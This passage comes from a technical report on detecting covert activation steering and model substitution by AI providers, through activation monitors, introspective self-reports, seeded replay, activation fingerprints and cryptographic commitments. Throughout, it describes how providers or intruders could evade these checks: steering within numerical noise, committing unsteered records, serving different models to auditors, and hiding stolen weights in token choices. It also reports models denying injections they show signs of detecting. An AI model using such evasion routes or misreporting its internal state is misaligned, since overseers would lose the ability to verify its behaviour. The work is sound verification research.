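The two states coincide only if g is zero. If the network is built from smooth functions, g is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near any point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a line in a square has no area. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing a setting of the weights for which g isn't zero. If the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the two states therefore coincide with probability zero.

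Trained weights aren't random, but training starts from random ones. Nikolaou and colleagues had shown that a finite amount of training preserves a related property, that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Mishra and colleagues rely on this to extend their result to trained models. A second theorem covers steering vectors made in the usual way, if the example texts vary enough in length and wording. A third shows that if a vector is chosen to match another prompt's state at one token, the match almost surely breaks at the next token.

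They tested this on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using ten prompts with a vector that suppresses refusals and ten with one that produces an "evil" persona. The SipIt algorithm tried each token in the vocabulary at the first position until the activations matched, then moved to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it always failed at the first token. When the researchers had it choose the nearest token at each position instead, it usually reconstructed the customer's real prompt. Running that prompt without steering produced an ordinary answer.

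SipIt considers only prompts of the same length, so the researchers also put up to 64 examples of harmful compliance before the question. With 32 or more, the model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. No search can cover every prompt, so the case against an exact match rests on the proof.

An auditor would still struggle to use the theorem as a test. It assumes exact arithmetic. To allow for numerical noise, the auditor would have to know how close a prompt's activations can come to a steered state, which Mishra and colleagues leave open. The theorem also applies to one fixed set of weights. If a provider builds the steering vector into a bias term, ordinary prompts produce the "steered" states in the altered model, so the auditor needs the original weights for comparison.

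A customer who sees only text can conclude little from this, because very different activations can lead to the same words. In the two-option example, a strength of 2 made the Alder and the Birch equally likely, and a hidden instruction could do the same through different activations. Mishra and colleagues found a similar overlap when they forced answers to harmful requests to begin with "Here". Llama 3 8B then complied 92.8% of the time, compared with 99.0% under steering and 3.8% with neither. A version with extra safety training never complied when the first word was forced, but complied 91% of the time under steering. Behaviour that no known prompt can produce might therefore hint at steering, but altered weights or an undiscovered prompt could also explain it.

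### Watching the activations

A provider can put a monitor on its own model's activations. In their analysis of when steering is detectable, Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, assume that normal activations vary around an expected value μ with covariance Σ. The best detector for a known vector v is then the score

s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ)

The monitor subtracts the expected activation from the observed one, gives less weight to directions that normally vary a lot, and scores how far the remainder points along the steering vector v. Steering at strength a shifts the average score by a·√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) standard deviations.

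Suppose v has length 1 and normal activations have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, so the shift is 2a standard deviations. If the monitor is set to flag 1% of unsteered requests by mistake, it catches 9% of steered requests at a strength of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 95% at 2. In the two-option example, raising the Birch's share from 50% to 55% takes a strength of 0.4, which the monitor would catch 6% of the time. Averaging the scores from 25 steered requests would raise the detection rate to 95%. A monitor can therefore detect a weak but constant push from 25 requests, while an auditor with only the text needed about 1,100 answers.

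Detection is easier in this example than in practice because the monitor is given the steering vector and the expected activations for each prompt. A real monitor has to check many possible directions. It also has to read the activations after the layer where someone adds the vector, and an intruder who can write to the residual stream might also be able to tamper with the monitor. A company that holds the weights can get the expected activations by running the same prompt on a separate, trusted machine.

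### Training a model to report steering

Rivera and Africa used the same reasoning to predict that a model could learn to detect that it is being steered. They fine-tuned seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report whether a vector had been injected and which concept it represented, such as "London". They added the vectors at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Training covered 500 concepts and included examples where the prompt suggested the wrong concept, the vector was random noise, or there was no vector.

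They then tested the models on 121 new concepts:

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

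In this test, none of the trained models reported an injection when there was none. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) later used the same kind of training to check its own measurements, and found that steered and unsteered cases were 5.15 standard deviations apart on new directions.

The results of the control tests, all on Gemma 2 9B, were less clear-cut. When the prompt asked about the wrong concept, the model still named the injected one 89% of the time, but this fell to 70% when earlier text strongly suggested another concept. In a test that varied the token at which the vector was injected, the false positive rate was 4% to 6%. A version of the model trained on injections a quarter of the way through its layers always claimed to detect an injection.

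When Rivera and Africa injected random noise, the model also denied any injection in 94% of trials. They count these denials as correct because they wanted the model to respond only to meaningful vectors. A security team that wants to detect any tampering would count them as misses.

Gemma reliably detected new steering vectors only if they pointed in a similar direction to the ones used in training. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of vectors from methods whose similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% from methods with a similarity below 0.3. An intruder who knew this could look for a vector that pointed in a different direction but still had the desired effect. Gemma also detected almost nothing at steering strengths below 1, compared with more than 90% at strength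 2.

Training the models to report steering didn't help them resist it. The researchers steered five of the models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions, and each gave the intended wrong answer more often after the training than before. For Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. One reason is that strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The signal that produces the report apparently doesn't correct the rest of the computation.

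The training also harmed the models enough that few companies would want to serve them to customers. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although applying the fine-tuning at 90% strength recovered some of the loss while preserving the model's ability to detect steering. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%.

### Models without this training

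Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether ordinary Claude models could already do this. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), he told each model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model noticed the injection before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength.

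The model gave no false positives in 100 trials, though the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%. It missed injections that were too weak, and the injected concept took over the answer when the injection was too strong. Sometimes the model denied an injection while plainly showing its effect. With the vector for "ocean", it reported detecting nothing and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

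A customer wouldn't know when to ask about an injection. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognized the injected concept.

Open-weight models give uneven results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". A customer whose model reported an injection would therefore usually not learn which concept had been injected.

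Some of these reports may reflect a general bias towards answering "yes". At one setting with a high detection rate, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. The bias doesn't explain all of the reports, because Lederman and Mahowald still found more reports of injection than of such absurdities at the layers they trusted most.

A model can also mistake an odd prompt for steering. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injections. Even when offered "textual manipulation" as an answer, they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*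 (2026) replies, in effect, that detecting an anomaly could be the first stage of introspection. Either way, an auditor who relied on these reports would get false alarms from unusual prompts, even if the provider hadn't steered the model.

Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually denied that this had happened, but when the researchers converted activations from its intermediate layers into word probabilities, they found clear signs of detection, which faded in the last few layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

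*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this reticence in Gemma 3 27B to a group of features that favour answering "no". An injection normally suppresses these features, which lets the model answer "yes". Removing the direction that controls refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised the false positive rate from zero to 7.3%.

### Who could rely on the model's report?

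A customer who distrusts the provider can't rely on the model to detect steering, because the provider decides whether to train it to do so. Even an honest provider might choose not to, both to avoid the loss of ability that comes with the training and because developers use steering in their own safety tests. A model that noticed the steering could behave differently during those tests.

The provider can also steer what the model says about being steered. In the experiments on Gemma 3, resetting the "no" features to their normal level cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1% while the injected vector stayed in place. Adding a single trained vector raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points. A provider could use the same tools to make the model recommend the Birch and deny that anyone had steered it. A provider that steers conditionally doesn't need to suppress detection,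 because it can leave the vector out when a customer asks about steering.

Even if the provider did none of this, the model's denial would be weak evidence that it isn't being steered. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance of steering, and the model reports steering 20% of the time when it happens and never otherwise. After a denial, the chance of steering is still about 8%.

The model's own report of steering is more useful to an honest company that fears an intruder in its serving software or a malicious plug-in like the one Yan and colleagues built. The company could keep the detection training as a separate add-on and switch it on only for test requests, so that customers never get the weakened model. It would have to make the tests resemble real shopping questions, because otherwise the intruder's trigger might not fire, and then ask the model whether it detected an injection.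 This could catch a strong steering vector made in the usual way, but it would probably miss a weak or unusual one. An intruder who recognized the add-on could also escape detection by not steering those requests.

The company also has the weights and can read the activations directly, which works even if the model doesn't report being steered. Self-report is therefore at best an easy extra check for the company. An independent auditor with access to a secret model could do the same detection training on a copy, but the copy's reports would only reveal steering on the auditor's machine. To check the service customers use, the auditor needs evidence from the provider's own servers, such as a compact record of the activations behind each answer.

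## How does re-running the computation expose a change?

An auditor who can run the specified model can check an answer after the customer has received it. The auditor runs the model on the prompt and the provider's answer and checks, token by token, whether the model would have produced that text. This check, known as replay, uses answers that customers actually received, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which topic or customer the provider has targeted. A customer who kept the prompt, the answer and the sampling settings could ask an auditor to check a single suspicious recommendation.

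Replay takes less computing than writing the answer did. A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, but the auditor already has all the tokens and can process them together. Karvonen and colleagues report that this processes three to five times as many tokens per second. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) claims that checking takes only about 1% of the original computation. That figure looks too low, because the paper's formula counts the tokens in the prompt but leaves out the work of processing the answer. Even with that work included, an auditor can feasibly check a random sample of a provider's traffic.

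### Fixing the random numbers

Because a model's answers are sampled at random, a dishonest provider can blame chance for an answer it steered. In the two-option example, the specified model recommends the Birch 27% of the time. Token-DiFR, one of two methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, removes most of this excuse by fixing the random numbers in advance.

Re-running the computation relies on Gumbel-max sampling, which the watermark described earlier also uses. This method adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. At temperatures other than 1, the engine first multiplies the random number by the temperature. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. If the provider and the auditor use the same seed, any difference between their chosen tokens must come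 from the logits.

Suppose the seed gives these random numbers at the token where the model names a product:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Birch | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Neither | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The reference run picks "Alder". The auditor scores the provider's token by how far its total falls short of the highest one:

gap = (highest total) − (total of the provider's token)

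The gap is 0 for "Alder", 0.1 for "Birch" and 3.0 for "Neither". Numerical noise can easily swap totals of 2.3 and 2.2, so the answer "Birch" doesn't prove that the provider changed anything. Noise would hardly ever put a token that is three points behind in first place. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, honest runs produced gaps above roughly 2 for one token in 10,000 and above roughly 4 for one in 100,000, not counting the few tokens that the auditor's sampling filters excluded.

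Suppose the provider steers at a strength of 3, which shifts the difference between the two products by 1.5 points in the Birch's favour. The steered model picks "Birch", and the auditor sees a gap of only 0.1. But on the next request the seed might add 0.8 to "Alder" and 0.5 to "Birch", making the reference totals 2.8 and 1.5. The steered model would still pick "Birch", and the auditor would see a gap of 1.3. Over many seeds, steering would change the choice on 35% of requests and leave a gap above 0.1 on 33%. With eight requests, the auditor would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one such gap. The earlier test, which only counted recommendations, needed 20 answers for a 91% chance of raising an alarm.

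The customer or the auditor has to choose the seed. A provider that chose it could try seeds until the unmodified model recommended the Birch, which would take fewer than four attempts on average.

### What Token-DiFR detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They compared honest runs on various GPUs and software set-ups with dishonest runs that used a 4-bit copy of the model, a KV cache stored at lower precision, the wrong seed or a slightly higher temperature. With the two smaller models, about 99% of the tokens in honest runs matched the reference exactly. With the wrong seed, 76% to 79% still matched, because many tokens in ordinary text are almost certain whatever the seed.

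The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a dishonest batch of tokens scores worse than an honest one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Token-DiFR detected the 4-bit copies with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens, or a few paragraphs. The result was a little weaker when they counted only false-positive rates up to 1%, the range relevant to an auditor who can't tolerate many false accusations. Under that limit, the AUC for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1 at 1,000.

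Smaller changes took more text to detect. The lower-precision cache in the same model took 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 went undetected even with 10,000 tokens, but a few thousand were enough when the auditor's hardware and software matched the provider's.

The shared seed also stops a provider from hiding a 4-bit copy by lowering the temperature until the copy's tokens have the right average log-probability. That adjustment reduced the accuracy of a test based on the average almost to chance, while Token-DiFR remained accurate.

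Averaging the gaps can hide a change that affects only a few tokens. The researchers made a sampler choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time, and the average gap did not reveal this change in the 30-billion-parameter model. When they counted only the very largest gaps, they detected the change perfectly with 10,000 tokens. An auditor looking for steering that changes only a product name would need to do something similar.

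In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on five commercial hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each host 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, where the engine adds no random numbers, so the auditor needs no seed. They compared about 500,000 tokens per host with their own runs at several precisions. Groq's answers were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit copy, as each had advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference.

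A host can show a large difference in this test without running a worse model. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for Llama's prompts, with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their result. The auditor therefore needs the whole prompt, including anything the provider adds. A host could also pass the test by using the right model at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else.

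### Comparing activations instead of words

When the provider and the auditor choose the same token, Token-DiFR gives no evidence about the computation behind it. The model's activations do give evidence, but a full set is too large to send with every answer. Those from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B alone take up 8,192 bytes per token. The provider can instead send a fingerprint, a short summary of the activations, which the auditor compares with a fingerprint from the reference run.

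**TOPLOC** (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the largest activations. The paper found that numerical noise affects these much less than the small ones. When the researchers recomputed the last layer's activations for 2,000 queries, 99.5% of the 128 largest values kept the same exponent (the part of a stored number that gives its rough size), compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

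The provider records these 128 values once every 32 tokens. Storing each value with its position would take 6 bytes, so TOPLOC saves space by encoding both in a polynomial. Suppose the provider kept only two values, 5 at position 1 and 9 at position 3. The line y = 2x + 3 passes through both points, so the provider could send just the coefficients 2 and 3. If the largest values in an auditor's reference run were also at positions 1 and 3, the auditor would put those positions into the formula, get 5 and 9, and compare them with the recomputed values. With 128 points the polynomial has 128 coefficients, and the whole fingerprint takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.

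The auditor rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. In tests of different GPUs and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches, while using the wrong model caused at least 125. Ong and colleagues also tested hidden system prompts. One that told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement when users asked about health caused at least 95 mismatches, and a short one about praising tacos caused at least 67. TOPLOC made no errors in these experiments, but Ong and colleagues warn that minor changes to a prompt or slight fine-tuning would be much harder to detect.

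**Activation-DiFR**, Karvonen and colleagues' second method, compresses the activations with random projections. The provider and the auditor use a shared seed to generate the same few random directions, measure how much of the activation lies along each, and compare the results:

distance = ‖P h − P ĥ‖

Here h is the provider's activation, ĥ is the auditor's, and the rows of P are the random directions. In the earlier two-number example, steering changed the activation from (1.0, 0.5) to (2.2, −1.1). Along the direction (1, 0), the measurements are 1.0 and 2.2, so the distance is 1.2. Along (0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to the steering vector, both measurements are 1.1, so the distance is zero. Several random directions are very unlikely to miss a large change by accident, but a provider that knew them in advance could look for a steering vector that they would all miss.

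Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit copies with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens. It also needed less data from the provider than TOPLOC. Detecting a lower-precision cache in Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of 0.999 took 0.31 bytes per token, compared with 0.63 for TOPLOC. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on a different type of GPU from the auditor's, the figures were 7.25 and 32 bytes.

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets a customer check a fingerprint without running the large model. A platform that connects customers with hosts trains two small networks for each model. The host runs the first, which compresses the model's last-layer activations for the prompt into a summary of about 4 KB. The customer runs the second, which uses the summary to predict a label the customer can also calculate from the prompt. The networks learn only from the specified model's activations, so the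 prediction should fail if the host used another model.

A host could cheat the basic version without running a language model, by searching for any summary that gives the right label. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore made the label also depend on a secret that the customer knows. The host receives only a transformed version of the secret, which goes into the first network together with the activations. This lets the host produce a good summary without being able to work out the label the summary has to match.

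Sun and colleagues tested five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters against six substitutes of up to 7 billion parameters. SVIP wrongly rejected 3.0% to 4.4% of honest answers and accepted fewer than 3% of substitutions. Combining the results of 30 queries would make both kinds of error very rare. The platform has to change the secrets regularly, because a host that collected several hundred prompts under one secret could often train an adapter that made a smaller model pass the check.

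SVIP is less suited to detecting steering. Its summary covers only the prompt, so a host could add a steering vector after the prompt without changing the summary. A host could also run the specified model on the prompt just to pass the check.

### How much can a provider hide in the noise?

None of these experiments tested a steering vector, but there is a mathematical limit to what a weak one can do without Token-DiFR detecting it. If steering changes the difference between two logits by at most t, it can only make the model output a token whose gap is t or less. A provider that wants to keep every gap below t can therefore multiply the odds in the Birch's favour by at most eᵗ at temperature 1.

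The honest runs in Karvonen and colleagues' study give an idea of how large t might be. Suppose the auditor ignores any gap that is no larger than the one exceeded by one honest token in 1,000. If the Alder and the Birch start out equally likely, the provider has this much room:

| Honest set-up | Gap that 1 honest token in 1,000 exceeds | Highest possible share for the Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 53% |
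| 30-billion Qwen model, four GPUs of the auditor's type | 0.72 | 67% |
| 30-billion Qwen model, one GPU of another type | 4.02 | 98% |

A provider could exploit this leeway by running the steered and unsteered models side by side and using the steered choice only when the gap was small enough. Doing this throughout an answer would raise the average gap and might reveal the steering. But if the provider did it only for the name of the product, a gap of 0.3 in an answer of 300 tokens would raise the average by just 0.001. For the Qwen model, the average gap in honest runs varied from almost zero to 0.02 under vLLM, and was 0.06 with different serving software. The researchers measured a smaller gap, 0.05, for the 4-bit copy, so an auditor who allowed for every kind of serving software an honest provider might use might also have to accept some undisclosed quantization.

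A small bias can still show up across many answers. Shifting the difference by 0.2, enough to raise the Birch's chance of being chosen from 50% to 55%, would change 5% of the choices, always in the Birch's favour. If the two products are evenly matched, numerical noise should change choices about equally in both directions. The auditor could count the changes in each direction, but would have to know which products to check.

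Fingerprint checks can also miss small changes. If steering moved a fingerprint a tenth as far as numerical noise did, and in an unrelated direction, the average distance would grow by only 0.5%. The auditor could detect smaller changes by averaging the differences before measuring their length, because averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a steady push. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers attackers who alter a model's weights or activations in ways that stay small at the final layer, where a fingerprint of the largest values would be taken.

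*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how much room recomputation error leaves for such attacks. In the paper's system, the provider records the activations at the boundaries between groups of layers, and the customer can have a trusted processor recompute selected groups. The researchers looked for small changes to the recorded activations that would alter the model's output. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, many successful changes were smaller than or close to the ordinary recomputation error, so no threshold could catch them without accusing too many honest providers. With 32-bit numbers, the error was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and even the smallest successful changes stood out.

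Jin and colleagues recommend using at least 32-bit numbers, although these take twice as much memory as 16-bit numbers. They also argue that a provider would rarely have time to calculate a change tailored to a request while the customer waits. That argument doesn't apply to a steering vector made in advance, but it would probably have to be larger because it isn't tailored to the request.

Checking each operation separately can leave a provider less room to hide a change. *TAO* (2025) sets a tolerance for every operation in the network. In the three models it measured, results from different devices typically differed by between one part in a million and one part in 100,000, and the differences did not build up steadily with depth. To change the result, a provider would have to coordinate many tiny errors. Any such scheme still leaves some room, and *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention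 for LLM Inference* (2026) treats changes within its error budget as noise rather than detectable attacks.

Deterministic inference could leave no room to hide a change. If the provider and the auditor both use Thinking Machines Lab's batch-independent operations, on the same type of device and with the same software, every token should match exactly. A steering vector could then go undetected only if it changed no tokens, and so had no effect on the customer. Karvonen and colleagues expect that auditors will still need statistical tests because real services use such varied equipment.

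### Can a provider compute the fingerprint afterwards?

A provider can produce an answer by any means and then run the specified model over the finished text to create a fingerprint. If a steered model recommended the Birch, the provider could run the unsteered model on that recommendation, record the activations and send them to the auditor. The fingerprint would match because the auditor performs the same computation on the same text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore say a match proves that the record can be reconstructed, not that the model generated the text.

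Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap in TOPLOC. A host could generate answers with a small, cheap model and use the large one only to compute the fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues reply that the host would still need the computing and memory to run the correct model, and so would lose much of the saving. That reply is reasonable if the host is cheating to save money, but not if it wants to influence customers. The extra pass is inexpensive for the same reason that an auditor's replay is, and a provider that profits from recommending the Birch may be happy to pay for it.

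Seeded sampling closes much of this gap because it lets an auditor check the text itself. The seed and the specified model determine almost every token, so the provider can't choose an arbitrary answer and justify it later. It can depart from the expected text only where the difference is small enough to pass as noise. An auditor can use fingerprints to detect subtle changes in the computation and Token-DiFR to check how the provider chose the words. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that combined the two kinds of check. Untrusted computers generated text, and validators checked their TOPLOC fingerprints and, separately, their sampling. The computers' operators didn't know which batches the validators would check, and they lost rewards if a batch failed.

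Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated how much freedom to choose tokens remains when sampling is seeded. They imagined an intruder who controls a company's server and steals the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. When two tokens are nearly tied, the intruder can encode information by choosing between them. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, re-running the computation with a known seed reduced the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the intruder could otherwise send. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

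This limit is much more useful against theft than against bias, because a thief needs trillions of bits, whereas choosing between the Alder and the Birch takes one. The seed restricts when the provider can make that choice, since the two names have to be nearly tied at the point where the answer picks one. But a provider with many customers doesn't need to sway all of them. It can leave most answers alone and favour the Birch only when noise could explain the choice.

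### Who can re-run the model?

Anyone with enough hardware can re-run an open-weight model's computation. An auditor can already check answers generated at temperature zero without the host's help. To check ordinary sampled answers, the auditor needs the host to accept a seed and disclose how it turns the seed into random numbers. vLLM already supports seeds and its code is public, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest that hosts adopt its sampling method or another common standard. Fingerprints require more cooperation, because the host has to compute and send them. Customers who can't run the model still need someone they trust to do it for them.

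If a model's weights are secret, only someone who holds them can do the reference run. The developer can check its own servers, which would help it find bugs and intruders. Rinberg and colleagues propose doing this on a separate, isolated server, so that whoever compromises the main service can't also tamper with the check. An independent auditor could do the same if the developer granted access to the weights. Jin and colleagues instead propose having a trusted processor at the provider's site recompute parts of the model and report to the customer only whether the results match.

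A match would not show that the model was fair, because the reference run would use the same weights and so reproduce any bias in them. A matching hash of secret weights has the same limitation.

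## What do commitments and cryptographic proofs add?

A commitment stops a provider from changing its evidence after it learns which answers an auditor will check. A cryptographic proof lets the auditor confirm a computation without re-running it, and sometimes without seeing the weights. Both could therefore help with secret models, which an outside auditor can't re-run. But they only tie the provider to a particular computation, which may itself favour the Birch.

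### Serving two models at once

In parallel serving, the provider uses the specified model to answer auditors but gives ordinary users something else. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a version called fairwashing, in which a provider uses a biased model for customers and an unbiased one under audit.

Even a provider that can't recognize auditors' requests can do this if the auditor asks for evidence only after receiving the answer. As with the fingerprints described earlier, the provider can then run the unsteered model over the finished text and send the resulting activations.

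In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, Liu (2026) tried this trick against a check modelled on SVIP, the activation summary described earlier. The check missed all 11 substitute models because the activations it examined came from the advertised model.

The remedy is to make the provider send a commitment with every answer, before it knows whether anyone will check that answer. If auditors' requests look like everyone else's, the provider has to decide how to treat each request without knowing whether an auditor sent it.

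### Commit, challenge and open

Most of these designs use a Merkle tree, which combines many records into one short hash. Suppose an answer has four tokens, and the provider keeps a record of the activations behind each. To keep the arithmetic small, let the records be the numbers 12, 5, 31 and 8, and let the hash of two numbers be

H(a, b) = the remainder when 3a + 7b is divided by 101

1. **Commit.** The provider combines the records in pairs, H(12, 5) = 71 and H(31, 8) = 48, and then combines the results, H(71, 48) = 44. It sends 44, called the root, along with the answer.
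2. **Challenge.** The auditor picks a token at random, say the third.
3. **Open.** The provider reveals the third record, 31, and the two numbers that connect it to the root, 8 and 71. The auditor calculates H(31, 8) = 48 and H(71, 48) = 44, which matches.

If the provider claimed the third record was 40, the auditor would get 75 and then 31, which doesn't match the root. With this toy hash, the provider could hide the lie by also changing the 8 to 33, because H(40, 33) is 48 again. A real hash function such as SHA-256 makes it practically impossible to find such a replacement.

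A SHA-256 root is 32 bytes however long the answer is. Opening one of 1,024 records requires 10 connecting hashes, or 320 bytes, plus the record itself.

A successful opening shows only that the record hasn't changed since the provider sent the root. The auditor still has to judge whether the record was correct.

### Committing the features at one layer

Liu's own design commits the provider to a description of the residual stream at one published layer, roughly halfway through the model. The provider passes the activations at that layer through a public sparse autoencoder and records the 32 most active features for each token. It builds a Merkle tree from these records and includes hashes of the prompt and the answer, so it can't reuse the tree for another conversation. This slowed the service by 18.5% when the server handled one request at a time, but by at most 2.1% when it handled 32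 together. The root and one opened record take 224 bytes.

The auditor judges an opened record by comparing it with a public library of 96 reference records from honest runs on known texts. For each feature in a reference record, the auditor divides the difference between the observed and expected levels by the level's normal variation. For example, if a feature should be at 6.0 and normally varies by 0.3, an observed level of 6.6 gives a result of 2. If the feature is missing, the result is 20. The auditor averages these results and rejects the answer if the average exceeds a threshold, which was 1.51 for the smallest model.

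Liu tested models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The check rejected all 17 attackers in the paper's main count and all 33 in its fullest list. Some attackers were other models whose activations Liu had mapped onto the expected ones. Others were trained further to imitate the expected activations, and the best of these scored 4.19. For the smallest model, Liu set the threshold at the highest honest score, so none of the 112 honest runs could exceed it. The true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.6%.

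The score may not work on ordinary questions. Liu calculates that a provider that invented its 32 features would score at least 44, because the library involves 1,472 different features and a record can list only 32. But honest records have the same limit, so an honest answer about vacuum cleaners would also score far above 1.51 if the auditor compared it with records of unrelated texts. The honest runs presumably passed because Liu compared each one with the reference for the same text. If so, auditors would have to send the library's own texts, which a provider could recognize and answer honestly. Liu suggests rotating in secret texts, which should be harder to recognize.

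Liu tested substitution but not steering. If the provider added a steering vector after the published layer, the record would not change, because a layer's activations depend only on the text and the layers before it. Steering can still work at later layers, and Rivera and Africa injected their vectors about two-thirds of the way through the model.

A vector added before the published layer would change the record, but the score counts only the features in the reference. A newly active "Birch" feature would affect the score only if it changed the levels of those features or pushed one out of the top 32. Losing one typical feature would add about 0.7 to the score, less than half the threshold.

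The provider can also send the steered answer but commit to a record from the specified model, so that every opening is correct. Liu found that serving a cheaper model while committing to the specified model's records took 97% as much time as honest service. As with TOPLOC, that expense would deter only a host that cheats to save money.

### Committing the logits

A record of the logits is more closely tied to the answer's words, because the logits and the random seed together determine each token. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, use this to audit a model whose weights stay secret:

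1. The developer publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. With every answer, the server sends a hash of the seed and the logits it used. It keeps the logits themselves for a limited time, at a cost of about 1 KB per token.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like anyone else's. Only after receiving the answer and the hash does the auditor reveal who it is and demand a proof.
4. The server runs the full-precision model over the same tokens and measures how far its logits are from the committed ones. It proves that it measured this correctly, and that the committed logits and seed lead to the words in the answer.

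One of the measures is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the two-option example, steering at a strength of 3 changes the probabilities from 73% and 27% to 38% and 62%, so the distance is 0.35. In tests on Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens in honest runs, 1.7% with an 8-bit copy, and 11% with a smaller Llama model.

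The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed the limit. Guo and colleagues chose a strict rule that they estimate would flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. They had only a few thousand answers to test, so they extrapolated this rate from the most extreme ones. The trade-off is that the rule flagged only 1.3% to 10.3% of the answers from 8-bit copies, and 42% to 99% of those from smaller models.

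Even a low detection rate is enough to catch a provider if the auditor checks many answers. Suppose a provider alters 10% of its answers and the test flags 1% of the altered ones. An auditor who checks 3,000 answers a day and tolerates up to three flags a day would have about a 35% chance of catching the provider on any one day, and would almost certainly do so within a month.

Recording the logits slowed the service by no more than 1%. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, but the provider needs them only for audited answers. Guo and colleagues' prototype runs the proving step inside a protected area of an Intel processor, although they describe their method as working without trusted hardware. It does not need special GPUs.

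*IMMACULATE* was not tested on steering. Its threat model assumes that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, and it excludes attacks that raise the provider's computing costs. A provider that honestly committed its steered logits might be caught if steering affected many tokens. If steering affected only the product's name, perhaps only one token in a 300-token answer would exceed the limit. That is 0.33% of the answer, well below the 1.7% average for an 8-bit copy, and the test let most answers from 8-bit copies through.

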